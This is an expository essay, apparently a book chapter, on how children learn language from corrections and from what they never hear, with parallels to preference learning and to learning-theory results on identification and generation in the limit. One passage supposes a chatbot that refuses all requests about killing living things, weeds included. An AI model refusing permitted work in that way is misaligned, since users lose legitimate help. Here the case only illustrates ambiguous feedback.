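The difference between a child's wording and her parent's is harder to interpret in a whole sentence than in a single plural. A child says "He turned the light on", which is correct, and her mother answers "Yes, he turned on the light." Morgan and colleagues use this example to argue that a child can't tell a correction from a mere rewording unless she already knows the grammar, as Marcus had also argued. Parents even reword their own sentences, so a child might reasonably conclude that reformulations are other ways of saying the same thing.

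Some evidence suggests that children react to corrections. Chouinard and Clark found that children often repeated or acknowledged a reformulation, and rejected it when the parent had misunderstood them. In a 1992 study by Michael Farrar, children just under two were two or three times as likely to imitate a grammatical ending when it came in a corrective reformulation as when it came in another reply. But they were also three times as likely to repeat their own error after a reformulation.

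Morgan and colleagues tested whether children's grammar was better after a reformulation than after a reply that simply carried on the conversation. Their data included more than 4,000 questions and more than 9,000 nouns that needed an article or similar word, about half of which lacked one. Adam used an article with his next noun 23 per cent of the time after a reformulation and 34 per cent after an ordinary reply. For Eve the figures were 29 and 37 per cent. Other comparisons, including ones restricted to the same noun within a turn or two, mostly showed no difference.

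They then looked for slower effects. They first removed the general upward trend in each child's grammar, because otherwise anything that accumulates with age would seem to help. Then they tested whether the frequency of reformulations helped predict a child's grammar over the following weeks, beyond what her earlier record predicted. It did, but the relationship was mostly negative, with more reformulations followed by fewer correct articles and questions.

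This is evidence against a quick corrective effect, but it does not show that reformulations do harm. The study had three children and used a lenient statistical threshold for articles because the series were short. Parents may also reformulate most when they sense a child is struggling. In the analysis of articles, the relationship turned positive for Eve and Sarah at the longest delays, so reformulations might have a benefit that takes a couple of months to appear.

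The 2024 study found similar immediate effects for plurals. After the 50 reformulations, the children attempted the word again only seven times, repeating the error five times and correcting it twice. A child who doesn't try the word again may still have learned something, so two corrections out of 50 is a poor measure of learning. The five repeated errors are more informative, though there are few of them. Marcus, Ullman and colleagues quote an older conversation in which a child said that her teacher "holded the baby rabbits". An adult used "held" in two questions about it, and the child answered with "holded" each time.

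Experiments can separate the effect of a correction from the effect of hearing the right form. Matthew Saxton did this in 1997 with invented irregular verbs, such as "pell", whose past tense was "pold". In one condition, children heard the past tense and repeated it. In the other, they first tried to produce it, usually getting it wrong, and then heard the right form. They learned much better in the second condition, with an effect of more than five standard deviations. A five-week study by Saxton and his colleagues in 1998 also found that children learned much better from corrections. These results don't settle the dispute, because children don't learn from every correction in this way.

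Waller and colleagues tested whether the advantage holds outside a lesson. They ran two preregistered experiments over video calls with three- and four-year-olds, who believed they were helping to repair a "dream machine". In the first experiment, 56 children described pictures with phrases such as "one snake and two snowmen". For 30 of them, the experimenter used the correct plural before the child spoke, and for the other 26 she used it afterwards. Both groups heard the correct plurals equally often.

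Children who heard the right form first reduced their errors from 68 to 48 per cent. Those who heard it afterwards went from 69 to 64 per cent, a change that chance could easily explain. But the game required the children to get the numbers right, and they may have paid little attention to the nouns. The second experiment therefore made the nouns the point of the game, and each of 99 children learned some words in each way. The two methods worked equally well, with errors falling from 81 to 55 per cent when the right form came first and from 85 to 61 per cent when it came as a reformulation.

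Children can therefore learn from reformulations when the corrected word is what they are trying to say. In both experiments, though, they learned no more from a corrected error than from hearing the right form first. Waller and colleagues suggest that Saxton found otherwise because the children in his study knew they were there to learn words and had never said "pelled" before. A four-year-old, by contrast, may have said "mouses" many times and strengthened the habit each time.

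In the first experiment, practice in saying the word may have mattered more than the order of events. The children who heard "snowmen" first then said it themselves, while those who said "snowmans" and then heard "snowmen" did not have to repeat it. The sessions also lasted about 15 minutes, with the test straight afterwards, so the results cannot rule out that the effects of corrections last longer, as Saxton's longer study suggests.

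### Whether children need it

Overregularization is conspicuous but rarer than its prominence in textbooks suggests. In a 1992 monograph, Marcus, Ullman and colleagues examined 11,500 irregular past-tense forms in the recorded speech of 69 children. The median child overregularized 2.5 per cent of them. The errors began after a period of correct use and continued at a low rate from shortly before age three into the school years. Children who said "comed" usually also kept saying "came".

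Their explanation gives correction only a small role. A child remembers irregular forms one by one and also has a rule that adds *-ed*. Retrieving "came" blocks the rule, but when her memory fails, the rule applies and she says "comed". She needs a stronger memory of "came", which she can get by hearing it more often. In line with this account, the more often parents used an irregular past tense, the less often their children overregularized it. Saying "comed" would then be a retrieval error, like saying "dog" for a horse despite knowing the word "horse", and her grammar would contain no wrong concept for a correction to remove.

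The low rate may understate how often children would get irregular plurals wrong, though. They got about 8 per cent wrong in everyday talk, according to Waller and colleagues, but more than two-thirds wrong in the tests before the two experiments. The tests made them name particular things, such as geese, that they might otherwise seldom mention. If a child never talks about geese, a recording of her speech won't show that she would say "gooses". These errors are consistent with the memory account, since a child who has barely heard "geese" has little to retrieve, but she clearly still has a lot to learn.

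A child has plenty of chances to learn the correct form besides being corrected. In the transcripts of Adam, Eve and Sarah, reformulations contained only about 5 per cent of the articles that adults used and 3 per cent of their *wh*- questions. Even if a child learns best by comparing the adult form with her own, she can do so silently whenever an adult speaks. English-speaking children stop overregularizing by about the age of ten, though few parents teach them the correct forms. In one case study, a boy who could not speak, and so could not have his errors corrected, still understood grammatical rules. His case shows that a child can learn a good deal of grammar without such corrections, though one child's comprehension cannot show how other children stop making errors in speech.

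Corrections also come too late to help children in all the ways theorists have wanted. Negative evidence is very powerful in Gold's mathematical results on language learning, but his ideal learner is told about sentences it has never produced. Morgan and colleagues point out that parents react only after a child makes a mistake and don't warn her in advance that a certain sentence is not English, so corrections cannot prevent errors she has yet to make. They conclude that a child with limited time still needs internal constraints, even if her parents correct her reliably.

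Children therefore cannot rely mainly on direct correction to recover from their errors. Parents let most errors pass, children seldom act at once on the reformulations they get, and they hear the correct forms far more often in other ways. Children also may not notice a correction, whereas in preference learning the training algorithm adjusts the reward model automatically. But a comparison between two answers does not identify which difference between them mattered, and the child who said "Nobody don't likes me" faced the same difficulty.

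The memory account explains how hearing "came" can lead a child to stop saying "comed". It works only where the language has a competing form, but a child may also extend a rule to a case where adults have no particular form of their own. She then has neither a correction nor a competing form to learn from, and her only evidence of the mistake is that nobody else talks that way.

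## Learning from what is never said

A child learning a language gets *indirect negative evidence*, the absence of cases that a learner would expect if the concept were wider. Adults say both "The water boiled" and "Daddy boiled the water", so a child who hears "The baby laughed" may say "Mommy laughed the baby", meaning that Mommy made the baby laugh. Children make such errors and later stop. No adult says "laughed the baby", but there are also countless good sentences that no adult has happened to say. The child must somehow tell the gaps that reflect a rule from the gaps that are accidents. An AI system that gets comments on very few of its answers has the same problem with the rest.

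### Why three dogs suggest "dog"

Suppose a teacher points to three animals, all dogs, and calls each a "fep". The learner thinks the word means either "dog", which covers 10 kinds of animal, or "animal", which covers 100, including those 10. Both meanings fit the examples, but if the teacher picks at random from the kinds the word covers, any particular kind has a 1 in 10 chance of being picked if "fep" means "dog" and a 1 in 100 chance if it means "animal". The probability of all three examples is then (1/10)³, or one in a thousand, under the narrow meaning and (1/100)³, or one in a million, under the wide one, so the examples favour "dog" by 1,000 to 1.

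Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) call this the size principle in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*. If a concept covers all *n* examples, their likelihood under it is (1/size)ⁿ, where size is the number of things the concept covers. Otherwise it is zero. The learner multiplies this likelihood by her prior, which is how plausible she found the concept beforehand. If "animal" covers ten times as many things as "dog" and she had thought it 50 times as plausible, one example would leave "animal" ahead by 5 to 1, and three would put "dog" ahead by 20 to 1.

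The absence of cats and horses counted against "animal", even though no example ruled it out. That absence becomes harder to attribute to chance as the learner sees more dogs. But the principle is not enough by itself, because she also needs a bias towards some concepts, as in the problem of Aldo's water sport. Without one, the best-scoring meaning would always cover exactly the animals she had seen.

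To test whether people reason like this, Xu and Tenenbaum showed 22 adults one or three photographs of things with an invented name and asked them to pick out the others with that name from a set of 24. They ran a similar test, using toys, on 36 three- and four-year-olds. The table uses dogs as the example, but the figures are averages over animals, vegetables and vehicles.

| Examples of a "fep" | Adults who accepted other breeds of dog | Adults who accepted other animals | Children who accepted other breeds of dog | Children who accepted other animals |
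|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three dogs of one breed | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three dogs of different breeds | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

When adults saw three dogs of the same breed instead of one, their acceptance of other breeds fell from 76 to 16 per cent, although the two extra examples contradicted nothing. In the children's test, the experimenter named the single toy three times, so both groups heard the word equally often. The children must therefore have been responding to the number of different examples, not just to how often they heard the word with a dog in view.

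In 2011 Spencer and colleagues challenged this result. When they showed the examples one at a time, for a second each, people accepted *more* breeds after three examples than after one. They concluded that the narrowing came from comparing objects side by side. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 experiments with 50 adults each to find out what explained the conflicting results. Whether the objects appeared together or in turn made little difference. The narrowing was large (between 1.1 and 1.4 standard deviations) when people saw the single examples before the sets of three, but it vanished or slightly reversed when the sets of three came first. Lewis and Frank suggest that by then people no longer treated a single example as the only one they had seen.

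### Who chose the examples

The factor of 1,000 depends entirely on the assumption that the teacher drew the examples from the concept. If the learner instead picks three dogs herself and asks of each, "Is this a fep?", the answer will be yes every time whether "fep" means "dog" or "animal". No cats came up only because she didn't ask about any. Both meanings give the answers a probability of 1, so the odds don't change, and they wouldn't change with 300 dogs either.

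Statisticians call the teacher's method *strong sampling* and the learner's *weak sampling*. In another 2007 study, Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people respond to the difference. In one condition, the experimenter pointed out three similar objects and named them. In the other, she named one, then asked the child to find two more and offered a sticker for getting both right. The children cautiously picked similar-looking objects, so they ended up with essentially the same three examples. Children and adults who had chosen the examples themselves applied the word more widely than those who had been shown them.

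The original study had only 14 adults and 24 children. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated it five times with adults. The difference was in the same direction each time but statistically reliable only twice. Pooling all the results gave an effect of 0.53 standard deviations, about a third of the 1.49 the original study found in adults. People do take account of who chose the examples, but less than the first result suggested.

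The same distinction affects how people learn grammar. Hsu and Griffiths (2016), in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, taught adults an invented language with four verbs. One verb appeared 18 times in one word order and never in a second order that two of the other verbs allowed. Some participants heard the correct sentences from an adult speaker of the language and the incorrect ones from a child. Others judged each sentence themselves and then learned whether it was correct. Both groups got the same sentences and the same information about which were correct.

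The overwhelming majority of participants who had listened to speakers judged the missing combination wrong, but most of those who had received feedback on each sentence judged it acceptable. The feedback group had noticed that it was missing, because they used it in only 20 per cent of their own sentences with that verb, but they did not take its absence to mean that it was wrong. However, listeners also rejected some combinations they had heard, and when Hsu and Griffiths left out the child's incorrect sentences, the difference between the groups was only marginally significant.

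### Silence in feedback on AI systems

Preference learning resembles the condition in which people got feedback on each sentence. In an earlier paper, *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning*, Hsu and Griffiths distinguished two kinds of learner. A generative learner estimates how often each sentence occurs, while a discriminative learner only classifies the sentences it is given as right or wrong. A language model starts out as a generative learner because it is first trained to predict text, and it gives low probability to forms that seem to be missing from that text. A reward model is discriminative, and nothing in its training lowers an answer's score because the answer never appeared.

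Like the children who chose their own objects, the system produces the answers that raters judge. Suppose a chatbot has learned to refuse all requests for violence against living things, when its makers meant it to refuse only requests that would wrong or injure someone. Raters approve a thousand of its refusals to help with attacks on people. If no gardener happened to ask about killing weeds, these approvals fit both concepts equally well, even though by the size principle so many human victims and no weeds should favour the narrower one.

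If nobody has marked an answer wrong, a reviewer may have read it and rightly approved it, read it and misjudged it, or never read it. Suppose that 1 per cent of a system's answers are harmful, that reviewers read a random 1 per cent of all its answers, and that they flag 80 per cent of the harmful ones they read and no harmless ones. If developers know only that nobody flagged an answer, the chance that it is harmful falls from 1 per cent to 0.992 per cent. If they also know that a reviewer read it, the chance falls to 0.2 per cent. Recording which answers reviewers read therefore makes the absence of a flag much more informative. It does not help with harms that reviewers can't recognise, because they would leave those answers unflagged however many they read.

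### What counts as a missed opportunity

Linguists have two main accounts of how children learn from what they never hear. *The Retreat from Locative Overgeneralisation Errors* illustrates both with the verb "pour", which English speakers use in "She poured water into the cup" but not in "She poured the cup with water". According to *entrenchment*, every use of "pour" is evidence against the missing pattern, even "It's pouring with rain", because a child who has heard the verb so often would have heard the pattern by now if it were possible. According to *pre-emption*, the evidence comes from hearing a different form with the same meaning. "She poured water into the cup" is evidence because the speaker could have said "She poured the cup with water" and didn't. Pre-emption also helps children separate "horse" from "dog".

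Jeremy Boyd and Adele Goldberg tested pre-emption in 2011 with adjectives like "asleep", which English speakers put after a noun but not before it ("the boy who's asleep", not "the asleep boy"). They taught adults invented adjectives such as "ablim", and those who had heard "the hamster that's ablim" tended to avoid "the ablim hamster". The effect disappeared when adults instead heard "the hamster, ablim and proud of itself", where the rest of the phrase explains why the adjective comes after the noun. So the adults discounted the absence of "the ablim hamster" when something else explained it, as the size principle requires.

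*Preemption versus Entrenchment* (Ambridge, Bidgood and colleagues, 2015) found evidence for the other account, entrenchment. The researchers asked people aged 5–6, 9–10 and 18–22 to rate errors such as "Daddy giggled the baby". The more common the verb was overall, the less acceptable the two older groups found the error, as entrenchment predicts. The verb's frequency in the closest alternative, "made the baby giggle", had no detectable effect.

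Studies like this have trouble separating pre-emption from entrenchment, because every pre-empting use of a verb also counts towards the verb's total uses, so the two counts tend to rise together. Researchers can avoid this problem by using invented languages, in which they can set each count separately. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that five such studies, published by Samara and colleagues in 2025, all supported pre-emption, and that three of them found no effect of entrenchment.

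English might also be a special case, so *The crosslinguistic acquisition of sentence structure* compares it with Hebrew, Hindi, Japanese and K'iche', a Mayan language. Children and adults who spoke each language rated causative sentences such as "Someone laughed the man". The ratings supported entrenchment, pre-emption and a third influence, the verb's meaning, though less strongly in K'iche', where the word counts were unreliable. Ambridge and colleagues then built a learning model that combined all three influences. Its predictions correlated with people's ratings at about 0.75 for verbs in its training data and 0.50 for new verbs. The model had no counts for the new verbs and had to rely on their meaning, which suggests that meaning can partly make up for missing frequency data.

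### Rare words and the tolerance principle

Yang (2015) argues that learning from absence is untenable given what children hear. Under Zipf's law, a few words and combinations make up most of what people say, and nearly all the rest are rare. If a permissible phrase comes up five times on average in everything a child hears, the chance that she never hears it is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 per cent, so the absence of a phrase expected that often is strong evidence that it isn't permissible. If the phrase is expected only once, she misses it 37 per cent of the time, so its absence is much weaker evidence.

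Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, searched 26 million words of recorded talk between children and their caregivers. They found 99 sentences of the type "made me laugh" but only 15 with "smile". Suppose English allowed "laughed me" and "smiled me", and people used each as often as they now use the longer form. A child who heard a tenth of that talk would almost certainly hear "laughed me" at least once, but would have about a 22 per cent chance of never hearing "smiled me". Since adults reject both, something besides the verb's own record probably helps them reject "smiled me".

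Yang's alternative relies on what children do hear. He points out that adjectives such as "asleep" behave like the words "here", "over" and "out" and phrases like "in bed". A child who learns that these words and phrases don't go before a noun can extend the restriction to "asleep" without noticing that they never hear "the asleep boy".

Yang uses his tolerance principle to decide when children should extend a pattern. A rule that could apply to *N* words is worth having only if it has no more than *N*/ln *N* exceptions, where ln is the natural logarithm. With more exceptions, he argues, a speaker would find words faster by memorising each one. The limit is 4 exceptions for 10 words and 21 for 100, so it rises more slowly than the vocabulary. Suppose a child has heard 7 of her first 10 verbs in causative sentences like "Daddy boiled the water". The other three count as exceptions but are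 within the limit, so she adopts the rule and says "laughed the baby". Later she knows 100 verbs and has heard 70 in such sentences. Thirty exceptions are too many, so she drops the rule and keeps only the causatives she has heard. She stops making the error without being corrected and without counting how often anyone says "laugh".

In 2016 Kathryn Schuler, Yang and Elissa Newport tested the threshold by teaching children nine invented nouns. The children extended the regular ending to new nouns when four of the nine were exceptions, which is exactly the limit, but not when six were. Goldberg replied to Yang in 2018 that the principle demands too many examples, because people often extend a pattern after hearing far fewer. The objection about rare words is also weaker against pre-emption than against entrenchment, because pre-emption counts occasions on which a speaker expressed the relevant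 meaning another way, and a few of those may be enough. Yang's learner in the example above also uses absence, since she counts the 30 verbs she has not heard in causative sentences as exceptions. But she uses the whole group of verbs to draw a conclusion about the rule, which is more reliable than drawing one about "smile" from "smile" alone.

Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi asked whether positive examples could be enough in principle. In 2007 they studied an ideal learner that considers every pattern a computer could produce and halves a pattern's starting weight for each extra bit its shortest description needs. Their results put a limit on how far such a learner can overgeneralize, and the reasoning goes like this:

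1. The learner predicts each sentence before hearing it. If it gives a share ε of its probability to sentences outside the language, it has too little left for the real ones.
2. That costs it at least 1.44ε bits of accuracy, compared with a learner that already knew the language.
3. If the language takes *K* bits to describe, the total cost cannot exceed *K* bits on average, however long the learner listens.
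4. The shares of probability it wastes on wrong sentences therefore add up to no more than about 0.69*K*.

With a language of 100,000 bits and 10 million sentences, the learner would waste less than 0.7 per cent of its probability on average. In 2017 Vitányi and Chater added that, for a broad class of sources, a learner given independent random draws will almost surely settle on the right source after finitely many. In Gold's more pessimistic results, the learner cannot assume that its examples are drawn at random.

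No real computer can run the ideal learner of 2007, and the 2017 result doesn't specify how many draws are enough. In both cases, the learner comes to predict whatever process supplies its data. A learner whose data come from people talking learns their language, but one whose data come from raters who never see certain cases can predict the raters perfectly and still have no evidence about those cases.

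### Language models trained on edited text

Researchers can remove sentences from a language model's training text to see which ones affect what it learns, but they can't do this with what a child hears. *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules* (2023), by Leong and Linzen, showed that a model can learn exceptions that such experiments could help explain. They trained a model on about as much text as a person encounters and tested it on verbs that resist the passive, such as "last" (nobody says "An hour was lasted by the meeting"). The model's judgments matched people's, including how bad each exception was. But how often a verb appeared in active rather than passive sentences only weakly predicted the model's preference.

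Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, then looked for the cause by removing, altering and adding sentences in the training data. They tested frequency, as in entrenchment, and whether the verb describes something that affects its object, since people accept "The cup was broken" more readily than "An hour was lasted". They found that each factor had its own effect.

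Removing a pattern from the training data doesn't necessarily teach a model to reject it. In 2024 Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald deleted every example of phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a training text. Models trained on the remaining text still learned the construction better than scrambled versions of it, apparently by generalizing from related phrases such as "a few days". Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, found something similar for the choice between "gave her the book" and "gave the book to her". English speakers tend to put the shorter phrase first. When the researchers edited these sentences in the training text to remove that tendency, the models' preference weakened. But models that had never seen such sentences still showed some preference for this order, presumably because short phrases tend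 to come first elsewhere in English too. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model will treat a behaviour as forbidden just because they left it out of the training data.

Two 2026 studies reach different conclusions about whether language models learn by pre-emption. Guo and colleagues measured surprisal, which rises by one bit each time a word's probability halves. For each verb, they calculated how much higher surprisal was for the unusual form than for the usual one. They compared 20 verbs that have one clear alternative form with 20 equally frequent verbs that don't. In one model, LLaMA-2 7B, the gap averaged 2.36 bits per word for verbs with a clear alternative and 0.91 for the others, as pre-emption predicts. Changing how often the alternatives appeared in further training also shifted the gap in the predicted direction.

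Wang and colleagues object that the gap in surprisal between an error and the correct form can grow without the error becoming any less likely. Suppose extra practice with "made me laugh" lowers its surprisal from 5 bits to 3 and also lowers the surprisal of "laughed me" from 8 bits to 7. The gap widens from 3 bits to 4, but the model now assigns the error a higher probability.

They therefore measured the error alone. They trained models of 115 million parameters on their collection of conversations and studied six verbs, including "laugh", "cry" and "sneeze". For each verb, they trained some models without any sentences of the type "made me laugh", and others without the same number of other sentences containing that verb. Pre-emption predicts that the models trained without the "made" sentences would assign a higher probability to errors such as "laughed me". For most of the verbs, they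 assigned a lower one. Removing the "made" sentences for every verb at once, 7,452 in all, had the effect that pre-emption predicts, but it was weak.

The models seem to have treated "made me laugh" as a sign that "laugh" can take an object. Many English verbs, such as "boil", appear in both patterns, so a model that has learned to connect the patterns may treat one as evidence for the other. During training, the probabilities of the two forms also tended to move together after the model processed a "made" sentence. Boyd and Goldberg found the reverse in adults, who took hearing one form as evidence against the other.

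The study covered one construction and one type of small model, which learned from text alone without knowing what the speakers meant to say. Larger models with more data might behave differently. Even so, the models trained on the full text learned to prefer "made me laugh" to "laughed me", so they acquired the exception without the verb-by-verb pre-emption that linguists have proposed for children.

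## What a learner can identify with few corrections

Much of the dispute over whether children need correction goes back to E. Mark Gold's 1967 theorem. Gold asked which languages a learner with unlimited time and memory could work out from correct sentences alone. The theorem applies to concepts of any kind, and later theorists have extended Gold's approach to labels, questions and the outputs of AI systems. Their results suggest that the choice of cases to correct often matters more than the number of corrections.

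### Positive examples alone

Gold's learner has a hypothesis class, the set of concepts it can consider, including the intended one. A presenter shows it an endless sequence of positive examples, one at a time. The presenter may choose any order and repeat examples, but must eventually show every positive example of the concept. After each example the learner names a concept, and nobody tells it whether it is right. It succeeds if, after finitely many examples, it names the correct concept and never changes its answer. Gold called this identification in the limit. A class is identifiable if a single learner succeeds for every concept in it, whatever order the presenter chooses. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) observes that this set-up resembles early childhood, because the people around a child keep uttering valid sentences and give few negative examples.

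Suppose the class contains every finite set of whole numbers and also the set of all whole numbers. No learner can identify it, by an argument that Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, sets out for classes of this kind:

1. The presenter shows the number 1 over and over. This is a legitimate way to present the set {1}, so a successful learner must eventually name {1}.
2. The presenter then shows 2 over and over. The whole sequence is now a legitimate way to present {1, 2}, so the learner must eventually name {1, 2}.
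3. The presenter adds 3, then 4, and so on, each time waiting until the learner names the finite set it has seen.
4. Continued for ever, the sequence includes every whole number, so it is a legitimate way to present the set of all whole numbers. But the learner has changed its guess infinitely often and never settled on that set.

A learner can escape this trap by guessing "all whole numbers" early. It then fails on some finite set, because no further examples from that set can contradict the guess. Similarly, if a child's grammar allows everything in English plus "comed", hearing only correct sentences will never contradict it.

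Johnson corrects several common misreadings of the theorem. The difficulty comes from how the concepts in a class overlap, not from how complicated each one is. A class with only one language is trivially identifiable, however intricate the language, and so is an infinite class in which no two languages share a sentence. The theorem also covers every possible learner, including those that have biases or treat the absence of a sentence as evidence. Three dogs suggest "dog" rather than "animal" because the learner can assume that the teacher was equally likely to pick any kind of animal the word covers. Gold's learner can't assume this, since the presenter can hold back the number 2 for as long as it takes to mislead the learner.

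In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes a learner can identify from positive examples. Every concept in the class must have a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its members that no strictly narrower concept in the class contains in full. Once a learner has seen the tell-tale, it can name the concept without risking that the true concept is narrower. In Gold's class, the set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers is a narrower concept in the class.

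Concepts can nest inside one another without causing this problem. One example is the class that contains the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The number 6 alone is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6, because any concept in the class that contains 6 also contains all its multiples. A learner that always guesses the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen will succeed on every concept in this class.

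Exceptions can make even a simple class of concepts impossible to identify from positive examples. Suppose a system can consider the concept "every request is acceptable" and also, for each possible request, the concept "every request except this one is acceptable". If there are infinitely many possible requests, the first concept has no tell-tale, because however many acceptable requests the system has seen, infinitely many of the narrower one-exception concepts still fit.

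### Labels for right and wrong cases

Gold proved that any countable class is identifiable if the presenter instead shows every case, with a truthful label saying whether it falls under the concept. A class is countable if its concepts can be put in a numbered list, which is possible whenever every concept has a finite description. The learner names the first concept on the list that fits all the labels so far.

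Suppose the intended concept is number 50. Each of the 49 concepts before it differs from it on at least one case. When the presenter shows that case, the label permanently rules out the earlier concept. Once all 49 are ruled out, the learner names number 50, which no truthful label can rule out. With positive examples alone, the learner can get stuck on an earlier concept that is too broad, because it differs from the intended concept only on cases that the presenter never shows.

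The proof uses at most 49 of the labels, one for each wrong concept ahead of the right one. So corrections can be extremely sparse and still identify the intended concept, provided they fall on cases where it and the alternatives disagree.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, applied these ideas to AI systems that produce false statements. Their detector receives an endless supply of true statements and can check whether the system would produce any given statement. It must eventually settle on whether the system ever produces a false one. They proved that a detector can do this for a class of concepts exactly when a learner can identify any concept in that class from positive examples.

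One half of the proof is easy. A detector that can identify the set of true statements can go through all possible statements in turn and look for one that the system produces but the set lacks. The other half turns a detector into a learner:

1. List the concepts in the class, and drop any that lacks a true statement the learner has seen. This eventually removes every concept that leaves out part of the truth.
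2. Pretend that each remaining concept is the complete output of some AI system, and run the detector on it. The detector eventually objects to every concept that includes a falsehood.
3. Name the first concept on the list that passes both tests, which will in the end be the set of true statements.

Detecting errors is therefore no easier than identifying the truth from positive examples, which Angluin's condition rules out for many classes. (Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the class of multiples, but that is a slip, since the class is identifiable. Their theorem does not depend on it.)

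If the detector also sees false statements labelled as false, it can succeed for every countable class by reporting that the system makes no errors until it finds that the system would produce a statement labelled false. Karbasi and colleagues present this as theoretical support for preference learning and other methods that use human feedback. The support is limited because the proof requires every false statement to be labelled eventually. Until one of the system's own errors is labelled, the detector reports that a faulty system makes no errors. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled falsehoods a detector needs.

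Feedback can also carry less information than a label. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, studied a learner that is told only that one of two cases fits the concept and the other doesn't, not which is which. Suppose the learner has two candidate concepts that share no cases, such as the odd numbers and some of the even numbers. One positive example would decide between them, but pairs with one case from each candidate fit both, however many pairs the learner sees. Pairs work well for other classes of concepts. If each candidate covers every case but one, every truthful pair must include the case that the true concept leaves out, so two different pairs reveal it.

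### Correct answers without the whole concept

A chatbot only has to give acceptable answers, not say which answers are acceptable in general. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed that this is a much easier task. In their version, called *generation in the limit*, a learner must produce new cases that fall under the concept and, after some point, never produce a wrong one. A learner can do this from positive examples alone for any countable class of infinite concepts, including classes that it could never identify. For example, if it cannot tell whether the concept is "even numbers" or "multiples of four", it can keep producing multiples of four, which fall under both.

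Playing safe narrows what the learner produces. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) explains that the original method could end up producing a vanishingly small share of the correct cases. A later method by Kleinberg and Fan Wei is guaranteed to produce half of them in the long run, the best possible guarantee. Playing safe also works only when the learner chooses the cases. A chatbot that must decide which requests to refuse cannot restrict itself to easy ones, because its users choose what to ask.

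Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, asked what happens if the learner can also ask whether particular cases fall under the concept. They found that no fixed number of such questions makes any new class generatable. Suppose a learner succeeds with at most ten questions. A second learner can imitate it without asking any:

1. Whenever the first learner would ask about a case, the second assumes that the answer is no, unless the case has already appeared as a positive example.
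2. Some of these assumptions are wrong at first. But every case that falls under the concept eventually appears, and the second learner then changes that answer to yes and works through the first learner's steps again from the beginning.
3. With at most ten questions, the answers can change only finitely many times. After the last change they are all correct, and from then on both learners do the same thing.

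This argument does not depend on what the learner is trying to output, so it also applies to identification. If a learner cannot identify a class from positive examples alone, letting it ask any fixed number of questions, however large, will not help.

Bai and colleagues describe classes that a learner can generate from only if it can ask an unlimited number of questions. They also show that such a learner can identify any countable class. It asks about every possible case in turn, which gives it all the labels it would get in Gold's more informative setting, and names the first concept that fits the labels so far.

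Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that a limited number of questions can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. They consider a finite list of candidate languages and ask how many examples guarantee that the learner will make no more mistakes, whichever language is the right one. A learner can always find a sentence that belongs to one candidate and not to another. Asking whether that sentence belongs to the right language eliminates at least one of the two, so *f* truthful answers remove at least *f* candidates. This helps because the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of candidates, or faster.

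For one simple family of languages over a two-letter alphabet, 2^(*c*(*s* − 1) + 1) examples are always enough, where *c* is the number of candidates and *s* measures the complexity of each. With ten candidates and *s* = 5, that is 2⁴¹, or about 2.2 trillion examples. Asking five questions leaves at most five candidates, which reduces the number to 2²¹, or about 2.1 million.

Bai and colleagues study whether the learner will ever succeed, however long it takes. Every correct case turns up eventually, so the learner can get the answers to a fixed number of questions by waiting. Butoi and Cotterell instead study how long success takes. With a finite list of candidates, the learner would eventually succeed without asking questions, but asking them lets it succeed sooner.

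Even then, the benefit depends on the candidates. Butoi and Cotterell construct a set in which no question is sure to eliminate more than one. With ten symbols, there are ten candidate languages, each of which requires nine of the symbols to appear exactly once and lets the remaining one appear any number of times. All ten languages contain the 3,628,800 strings in which every symbol appears exactly once. After eight questions, two candidates may remain, and the presenter can show all of these shared strings without helping the learner choose between them. A ninth question would identify the language without any examples. For languages with more complex structure, such as nested brackets, no algorithm can calculate how many examples would be enough.

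The learner can make few mistakes even during a long wait. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) proved in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* that with a finite list of *N* candidates, a learner can limit itself to log₂*N* mistakes in total, which is 20 for about a million candidates. Their learner gives every candidate a weight of 1 and always produces the new case with the most total weight behind it. A candidate's weight doubles whenever it fits the next example but would have ruled out what the learner just produced. The intended concept therefore doubles in weight at each mistake, while the total weight never rises above *N*, so the learner can make at most log₂*N* mistakes.

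But the last mistake can come very late. If two candidate concepts share a million cases, the learner may produce shared cases without a mistake until they run out, and then guess wrong. Its perfect record until then is no evidence about which concept is intended. Rescorla's diaries recorded something similar in children who used a word correctly for a month before overextending it.

### How many answers a concept takes

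A learner that asks *n* yes/no questions can distinguish at most 2ⁿ concepts, however it chooses the questions, because there are only 2ⁿ possible sequences of answers. Ten answers, for example, can distinguish at most 1,024 concepts. Whether a learner can get close to this limit depends on the class of concepts.

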